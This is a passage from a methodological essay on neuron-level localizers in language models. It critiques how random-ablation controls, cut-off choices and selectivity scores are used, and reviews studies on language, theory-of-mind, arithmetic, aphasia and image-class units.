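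One bad draw could explain this result. If two of the draws left the score near 80%, the third must have lowered it to about 38%, which is roughly the score the same model got after ablation of its top 0.125% of language units. That could happen if the third draw included a few units on which the model depends heavily. Suppose zeroing any one of 15 particular units would ruin a model's performance. A random 1% of the network would include at least one of them 14% of the time, so at least one of three draws would do so in about 36% of studies. Publishing the result of each draw would reveal such cases, whereas an average makes a large drop in one draw look the same as a moderate drop in all three.

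Researchers also need to decide which units can be drawn for the random comparison set. AlKhamissi and colleagues excluded the units they had selected, which makes little difference at narrow cut-offs. Without that rule at a 5% cut-off, one random unit in twenty would also be a selected one, so the difference between ablating selected units and ablating random ones would look slightly too small.

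The remaining units can still be selective for language, so this control compares the most selective units with typical ones. To compare selective units with unselective ones, a researcher should draw the control units from those with scores near zero. The difference would probably be larger with that control. Because the two controls make different comparisons, a paper should state which one it used.

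Selected units are also often concentrated in certain layers, while randomly drawn units are spread across all layers. Damage to an early layer passes through every later layer, while damage to the last layer affects only the output. If the selected units are mostly in sensitive layers, they will look important even if other units in those layers matter just as much. Drawing as many random units from each layer as the selected set contains corrects for this.

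Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*, used such a control when they ablated units that track the structure of Chinese text. They found these units by frequency tagging, which identifies units whose activity follows the rhythm at which phrases and sentences recur. They kept every unit that met their criteria instead of choosing a percentage, which gave 1,337 units in Llama 2 (0.39% of all units) and 1,681 in Llama 3 (0.37%). Ablating these units drove accuracy on a reading-comprehension test towards chance, while ablating random units matched by layer did not significantly lower it.

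Layer matching makes this better evidence than an unrestricted random control. It rules out that any units in the same layers would have done equal damage, but not that the selected units did more damage because they had larger activations. Yang and colleagues also multiplied the activations of the selected units by various factors instead of removing them, and this improved Llama 2 within a narrow range of factors. Scaling complements a sweep of cut-offs because it changes the strength of the intervention while the set of units stays the same.

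Activation size matters most for ablation to zero, because zeroing a unit changes it by an amount that grows with μ². If a localizer selects units with very large activations, removing them may cause much of the damage, whatever they respond to. To match for size, the researcher can sort the units in each layer into, say, ten groups by average magnitude, then draw as many random units from each group as the localizer selected from that group. If the localizer selected every very large unit, no match exists for them, and the researcher can run the ablation with and without those units.

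Even then, a localizer may select the same coordinate at the outputs of many consecutive transformer blocks, and ablating all of these units keeps the coordinate silent through much of the network. A random 1% of these units in LLaMA-3-8B would instead touch about 1,130 of the 4,096 coordinates, most of them in only one block, and later blocks could partly restore what was lost. For a fairer control, the researcher can shuffle the coordinate numbers once, apply the same shuffle in every block, and ablate the units that the selected set then points to. This control has the same number of units in each block and the same runs of repeated coordinates, but not the same selectivity. Matching size as well would be harder, because a coordinate's typical size can change from block to block.

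### Choosing the cut-off by its result

Even with a separate benchmark, a second circularity arises if the researcher tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the best ablation result. The researcher has then used the benchmark to choose the units, so it no longer gives an independent estimate of how much they matter.

The best cut-off also depends on the measure. In the study of grammar units, the total drop is largest at 5%, the difference from random units at 1%, and the ratio at 0.5%. A researcher could defend any of the three after seeing the results. The ratio is especially unreliable when ablating random units has almost no effect. For the language units on BLiMP, it rises from about 70 at 0.125% to more than 100 at 0.25%, mainly because the random drop is slightly closer to zero at 0.25%.

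The best of several results is too high on average, as it is when choosing among settings in cross-validation. If the true difference were the same at four cut-offs and the estimates had independent errors with a standard error of two points, the largest estimate would be about two points too high on average. The bias is smaller here because wider sets of units include the narrower ones, so the errors are correlated, but it grows if the researcher chooses the cut-off separately for each model.

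Fixing the cut-off beforehand removes the bias. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 1% in their main analysis, the same main cut-off as in the language study, and put the results for 0.5% and 5% in appendices. They are therefore unlikely to have chosen 1% because it gave the largest difference. A fixed cut-off can still be a poor one. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only the top 1% of units for their reasoning localizer, and only the top 1% and 2% for theory of mind. They note that these percentages may not match the number of specialised units, and they plan to vary them. If such an ablation has little effect, the cut-off may have been too narrow.

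Researchers can plot the effect of ablation at every cut-off, for both selected and random units, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off. For a single significance test, they can compare the largest difference across all cut-offs with the largest differences that random rankings produce. Each random ranking is tested at the same cut-offs as the real one, so it has the same number of chances to produce a large difference by luck.

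A study that needs one set of units, for example to compare models, can choose the cut-off on a separate tuning set. BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs for each point of grammar, so a researcher could use 500 to select units, 250 to choose the cut-off and 250 for the final measurement. The final measurement should also use new random units. If the researcher chose a cut-off because its random units happened to do little damage, reusing those units would bias the final measurement, even on new sentences. Nested validation, described earlier, applies the same separation when data are scarce.

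### A cut-off chosen for stability

A researcher can also choose the cut-off by a criterion other than the ablation result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, where they tried to imitate aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. They studied Broca's aphasia, in which people speak with effort and leave out grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but make little sense.

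The researchers used two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. In OLMo, a unit was one internal dimension of a feed-forward module. In OLMoE, a unit was one expert, which is one of 64 small modules in each layer, and the model uses eight of them for each token. The researchers trained each model further on transcripts of people with one form of aphasia, then ranked units by how much their weights contributed to that training instead of selecting them with a localizer contrast.

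To choose a cut-off, Wang and colleagues ablated units one at a time and, for each type of grammar in BLiMP, ranked the units by how much they mattered. They then took the top 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the aphasia-related units and averaged each set's ranks on each type of grammar to get a task profile. The profiles from 1% to 5% all had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the profile at 2%, so they chose 2%.

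One advantage of this criterion is that it does not use the clinical test on which the researchers later measured the damage. It also supports the claim that the types of grammar the selected units are most associated with do not depend much on whether the researcher takes 1% or 5% of the units.

Some of that agreement is automatic, because the sets are nested and the top 1% makes up half of the top 2%. If the units' ranks were unrelated, the profiles of two nested sets would have a correlation of about √(smaller size / larger size). For comparisons with the top 2%, that gives 0.71 for the top 1%, 0.82 for the top 3% and 0.63 for the top 5%. The observed correlations are higher, so the units share a profile to some extent. But that profile may not be specific to one form of aphasia, because in OLMo the units for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia had very similar profiles, and both were stable.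 Profiles from random sets of the same sizes would give a better baseline.

Stability does not show that 2% is the right number of units, or that ablation would give similar results anywhere between 1% and 5%. A profile describes which tasks the units are associated with, and it can stay the same while the effect of removing them changes. In the study of grammar units, the sets selected using two halves of the sentences were about equally similar at 1% and 5%, but the difference between selected and random ablation fell from 5.9 points at 1% to 2.5 points at 5%.

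The sweep up to 10% covered only the profiles. To measure damage, Wang and colleagues replaced the weights of the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of units with random values, which scrambles a unit's output, whereas zeroing would silence it. They then gave the models a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored from 0 to 100. Altering random units in the same way also lowered the scores, but altering the aphasia-related units lowered them more, most clearly at the larger cut-offs.

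The widest cut-off tested was 2%, so it is unclear whether the difference would have kept growing at wider cut-offs or begun to shrink, as it did for the grammar units by 5%. The comparison with random units is more informative than the clinical threshold, under which a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a drop of little more than a point would put any of them below the threshold.

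## Whether selectivity predicts what the network needs

A selectivity score measures how a unit responds, while ablation measures what happens to the output without it. A standard approximation shows how the two are related. If L is the model's loss on some text (lower is better) and a is a unit's activation, setting the unit to zero changes the loss by about

−a × ∂L/∂a,

where the gradient ∂L/∂a measures how sensitive the loss is to that unit. A t-statistic depends only on a, so it carries no information about the gradient. A unit can separate sentences from non-words perfectly and hardly affect the output, because later layers give it little weight or because other units carry the same signal. Conversely, a unit with the same large activation for every input has a t of zero, but the model may fail without it.

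### Theory of mind and arithmetic in larger models

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa and colleagues tested whether high-scoring units are the ones the network needs. Two of them had worked on the original language localizer. They applied the earlier theory-of-mind and arithmetic stimuli to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

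In each model, they ranked units by Welch t and compared the effect of zeroing the top 1% with that of zeroing the bottom 1%, which had the lowest t-values, and 15 random sets of the same size. They tested theory of mind with false-belief questions from ToMi (231 questions about short generated stories), OpenToM (686 about longer stories) and FanToM (642 about conversations that people join and leave). They tested arithmetic with 4,914 multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark. The vision-language models answered questions about images from MathVista (540 questions) and MMStar (1,500).

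Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the random or bottom units on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either of the other sets. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than ablating the units selected for theory of mind.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the sets matter equally, because each model counts as only one observation. To reach p = 0.05 in a paired t-test, the average difference must be at least 1.24 times its standard deviation across models when there are five models, and 0.67 times when there are 11. The MATH result is also one of a dozen comparisons with no stated correction for multiple tests, so it needs replication. The result for the arithmetic units is harder to dismiss because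 the direction was the same on three benchmarks, though all three tests used the same models.

### The original results for the same two abilities

AlKhamissi and colleagues had already found mixed results with these localizers in ten smaller models. They concluded that three models had specialised units for reasoning and four for social inference. The table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy after they ablated the top 1% of units or an equal number of random ones. A negative number means accuracy rose. ToMi has false-belief questions about a person who did not see an object being moved and true-belief questions about a person who did. The last column averages the two types.

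| Model | MATH: selected / random | ToMi, false belief: selected / random | ToMi, both types: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 8.2 / −1.3 | 32.9 / 32.9 | 10.4 / 11.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.1 / 1.9 | 16.5 / 4.3 | 8.2 / 5.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3 / 2.4 | 15.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 / 3.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | −0.5 / 1.1 | 3.0 / −8.7 | 1.4 / 1.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 3.9 / 0.6 | 14.3 / 3.8 | 6.4 / 7.1 |
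| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 / 0.3 | 0.4 / −6.9 | 0.7 / 0.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 3.8 / 1.2 | 16.0 / 5.9 | 7.8 / 3.9 |
| Falcon-7B | −1.0 / −0.4 | 0.4 / −2.5 | 0.5 / −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 / 2.6 | 4.3 / 5.5 | 0.6 / 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.0 / 9.4 | 4.8 / 34.9 | 3.8 / 17.1 |
| Mean | 3.2 / 1.8 | 10.8 / 7.9 | 4.9 / 4.8 |

Ablating the selected units hurt MATH performance more than ablating random units in six models and less in four. The average difference of 1.4 points gives a paired t of about 1.4 across the ten models, which is not significant. Phi-3.5-Mini accounts for about two thirds of that difference. If other models vary as much as these do, a study would need about 40 models to detect a difference of this size reliably.

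AlKhamissi and colleagues' published scores give little support to their expectation that removing reasoning units would hurt most on the hardest questions. They name Phi-3.5-Mini, Gemma-1.1-7B and LLaMA-2-13B as models that show this pattern, but Phi-3.5-Mini lost 14.0 points on the easiest of the five levels and only 4.6 on the hardest, where it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma-1.1-7B shows no steady trend. LLaMA-2-13B did lose more on the hardest level than on the easiest, but its average score was only 29% before ablation.

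The theory-of-mind units look more promising on false-belief questions, where removing them hurt performance more than removing random units did in seven models. However, a model can fail these questions without losing any ability to reason about beliefs. The right answer is the object's old location on false-belief questions and its new location on true-belief questions, so a model that always names the new location gets every false-belief question wrong and every true-belief question right.

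Phi-3.5-Mini shifted towards that strategy after both kinds of ablation. Its false-belief score fell from 51% to 18%, while its true-belief score rose from 86% to more than 96%. Averaging the two question types removes much of the effect of such a shift. On this average, ablating the selected units lowered scores by about as much (4.9 points) as ablating random ones (4.8). Qwen2.5-3B has a large influence on this comparison, and without it the average drops are 5.1 and 3.4 points. Ablating 2% of units instead of 1% gives drops of 8.7 and 7.6 points over all ten models.

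The later study therefore fits the original results better than its abstract might suggest. Both studies include Phi-3.5-Mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. In the original MATH results, the selected and random sets differed by less than half a point in three of these four models.

### Possible explanations

Ten stories per condition are too few to select units precisely, as the earlier inflation figures for small stimulus sets showed. If most of the selected theory-of-mind units scored highly by chance, removing them should do about as much damage as removing random units, as Jamaa and colleagues found. The difference in precision could also help explain why removing the arithmetic units did more damage to theory of mind. In the invented network from earlier sections, the top 1% of units have a mean true d of 0.44 when selected with 100 stimuli per condition, but only 0.20 with ten.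 The arithmetic set would then contain units that respond strongly to something in the text, while the theory-of-mind set would be closer to a random sample. But too few stimuli cannot explain why the arithmetic units did not stand out on MATH.

A poor control condition could make selectivity a weak predictor of what the network needs. The hard problems add or subtract numbers between 100 and 200, while the easy ones use numbers between 1 and 20. A unit that responds to three-digit numbers could therefore pass the contrast whether or not it helps solve the problem. The MATH questions cover algebra, geometry, probability and other topics, and many of them probably require little arithmetic with large numbers. MMStar matches the localizer even less closely, since it also tests visual perception and scientific knowledge.

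The false-photograph stories have a similar weakness. They contain no human agents, so units that respond to names or to people in general may score highly. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding a second contrast, with 48 stories about physical or emotional pain and 48 versions without the pain, and keeping only units that both contrasts select. This would add stimuli and remove units that respond to a peculiarity of one set, but not units that respond to a property common to both contrasts.

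The bottom set is a poor control for a different reason. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least active during the task, but they selected them by lowest t-value. A very negative t means that a unit reliably responds more strongly to the control stimuli. With 100 stimuli per condition, the bottom 1% of the invented network has a mean true d of −0.44, as far from zero as the top 1%. The control stimuli in the arithmetic localizer are also arithmetic problems, so the bottom units may help with small numbers. That could explain why removing them lowers scores on MATH.

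Negative activations add to the problem because the published formula applies the t-test to raw activations, whereas the original method compares their magnitudes. A unit that averages −4 on hard problems and −3 on easy ones would be in the bottom set under the published formula but in the top set under the original method. If the code follows the formula, the bottom set may include some units that the original localizer would have selected.

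The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate the letter of its answer. A damaged model may still give the right answer the highest probability but fail to match it to its letter, or generate something other than a letter. This would lower accuracy after any kind of ablation and could hide differences between sets of units. The difference in scoring is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the original scoring also gave little difference on MATH in three of the four models the studies share.

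General damage would most directly explain the cross-task result. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that theory-of-mind units were spread across layers, while arithmetic units were more clustered. Removing many units from a few layers may disrupt all processing of text, including stories about beliefs. To check this, researchers could test the model's grammar or next-word prediction after each ablation. They could also ablate the theory-of-mind units and test the model on MATH. If arithmetic units mattered more for arithmetic and theory-of-mind units more for theory of mind, general damage could not easily explain both results.

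Held-out stimuli would expose only some of these problems.

| Possible problem | Would held-out stimuli reveal it? | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few stories | Yes, the units' apparent preference would shrink sharply | Select units with more stories |
| Control stimuli differ in other ways | Only if the new stimuli separate those properties | Use hard problems with small numbers, or photograph stories with people in them |
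| Bottom units prefer the control | Yes, if the researcher also measures the bottom units | Ablate units with scores near zero |
| Answering by letter | No | Score the same ablated model both ways |
| General damage | No | Test each ablated model on unrelated tasks |

### Reliable units can have little effect

Kryvosheieva and colleagues had enough stimuli, and the two halves of their data mostly selected the same grammar units. Yet across all 67 points of grammar, with results averaged over seven models, they found no significant relationship between how repeatable the selected units were and how much performance dropped after ablation. If reliable selection were enough to find the units a model needs, the points with the most repeatable units should have shown the largest drops.

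With 67 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.24 to be significant, so a weak relationship remains possible. The overlap between halves ranged only from 63% to 95%, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect. The drops were averages over models that responded very differently, which adds noise.

The loss of accuracy after ablation also varied between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. Size does not explain the spread. DeepSeek and Mistral have 6.9 and 7.2 billion parameters, vectors of the same length, and 30 and 32 layers, so the researchers removed about 1,230 units from DeepSeek and 1,310 from Mistral. Yet Mistral lost almost 17 times as much accuracy as DeepSeek. The researchers give an average overlap between halves only for Gemma, so it is unclear whether more reliable selection contributed to its large drop.

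DeepSeek's grammar units might be redundant, with other units supplying the same information after the ablation. The model might also rely on many weakly selective units together, which a top-1% rule would miss. The ablation result alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, a localizer could select a stable set of grammar units that the model hardly needs for the grammar test.

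### Class-selective units in image classifiers

Researchers studied this question in image classifiers before localizers were applied to language models. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) examined AlexNet and VGG-19, two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories, in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They scored each unit with a version of the normalised index, using its response to its preferred category as A and its average response to the other categories as B. The index suits this case because activations in the main layers they studied cannot be negative.

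They then deleted one unit at a time from layers of 4,096 units and measured the change in the network's loss. Deleting more selective units tended to increase the loss less. The correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was −0.43 in one layer of AlexNet and −0.09 in the next, with similar values for VGG-19. Deleting some selective units improved overall performance.

This happened because overall performance is an average over all 1,000 categories. In the first of those AlexNet layers, 597 units had above-median selectivity and lowered the loss when removed. Deleting one of these units typically made the network worse at the unit's preferred category and slightly better at the others. An overall benchmark can hide the category-specific deficit that a localizer study is meant to find. Kanda and colleagues used the same 5,000 images to identify each unit's preferred category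 and to measure the effect of deleting the unit, so held-out images would have made this result stronger. When they deleted many units together, the networks performed best if they kept a mixture of selective and less selective units.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to drawing conclusions from single-unit ablation. If several units carry the same information, removing any one has little effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the information does not matter. Removing a unit from a trained network also cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present.

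They changed selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Penalising selectivity in ResNet18, an image classifier, raised its test accuracy on the Tiny ImageNet dataset by more than 2%. In ResNet20, trained on the CIFAR10 dataset, the penalty could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model tested.

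These networks can learn the task with units that are much less selective, but a network trained in the usual way may still use the selective units it has. The experiments also measure selectivity for image classes in fairly small classifiers, which may differ from selectivity for language in a transformer. A localizer study partly avoids the redundancy problem because it removes hundreds or thousands of units together. The ablation removes all the redundant units if they all score above the cut-off, but any that fall below it, as may have happened in DeepSeek, can still compensate.

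### Two rankings of the same neurons

A researcher can also rank units by their estimated effect on the output instead of their response. Wu, Zhao and Chen compared the two approaches in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026), an audit of 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for neurons inside the feed-forward modules selective for Chinese or for English, so "language-selective" means something different here than in the sentences-against-non-words localizer.

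They used 32 sentences in each language to select neurons and another 12 to measure the effect of ablation. Their main ranking used the absolute value of each neuron's activation times its gradient, which is the size of the estimated effect in the formula at the start of this section. They set the top neurons for one language to zero and tested whether the loss rose more for that language than for the other.

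Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. A reader could conclude that these models have separate machinery for Chinese but not for English.

In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with neurons ranked by the difference in activation between the languages, which is close to what a localizer does. The Chinese and English results were then each significant in seven of the nine. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although the counts are equal for the two languages. Even so, the new ranking must have changed the conclusion in at least two models for each language. The neurons that respond most to English are evidently not always the ones with the largest estimated effect on predicting English text.

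The gradient ranking is not necessarily better, because it estimates the effect of a small change in one neuron, while ablation makes large changes in many neurons at once. It may also give high ranks to neurons that matter for every language. The estimates are rough because there were only 12 test sentences per language. English selectivity ranged from 3.7 in one large model to −4.2 in another, though the researchers could not distinguish the negative value from zero. In all 17 models, ablation with the gradient ranking still hurt the targeted language more than the other one when the results for the two languages were added together.

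The audit also includes a test of whether selective neurons are sufficient to produce a behaviour. Wu and colleagues searched for neurons that responded to concepts such as Paris. In one representative model, the d′ of the most selective neurons fell from about 6 on the data used for selection to about 2 on held-out data, which is still a strong preference. But fixing one of these neurons at a set value made the text worse without steering it towards the concept, whereas adding a pattern of activity across the whole vector did steer it. Held-out validation correctly confirmed that many of the neurons were selective, but their selectivity did not let the researchers control the output.

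### The language result in all ten models

The best evidence for localizers is the original language result, which is much more consistent than the others. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of language units, all ten models scored lower on each of the three language benchmarks than they did after random ablation. The difference in average score ranged from 10.8 points in GPT2-XL to 36.0 in LLaMA-2-13B. All ten differences exceed the largest one on MATH (9.5 points, in Phi-3.5-Mini). A paired test across the ten models gives a t of about 10 for language, compared with 1.4 for MATH and 0.7 for false-belief questions.

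The direction was the same at the three narrower cut-offs in every model, so the result does not depend on the choice of 1%. Several models belong to the same families and are not fully independent, but the ten include GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral, Falcon and Phi. Testing on separate benchmarks rules out simple circularity. For this contrast, a high selectivity score helps find units that the models need.

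The language localizer may have succeeded for several reasons. It uses 240 stimuli per condition instead of ten, and its two conditions differ far more than hard and easy sums do. The benchmarks also match the localizer more closely, since every item requires the model to process sentences. This closer match makes the result harder to interpret, because units that support all processing of text would pass the same test.

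Within GLUE, the models lost much more accuracy on judging whether sentences are acceptable and on identifying sentiment than on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may depend more on units outside the language set. The same pattern would appear if the intact models scored near chance on the inference tasks, since they would have little accuracy to lose.

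A stricter test would use a task without words. The researchers propose running the reasoning and theory-of-mind localizers on multimodal models to find out whether the selected units also respond to pictures or sounds. One could also test the language units in these models. If removing those units ruined grammar but the model could still match shapes or sort photographs, general damage would be a much less likely explanation.
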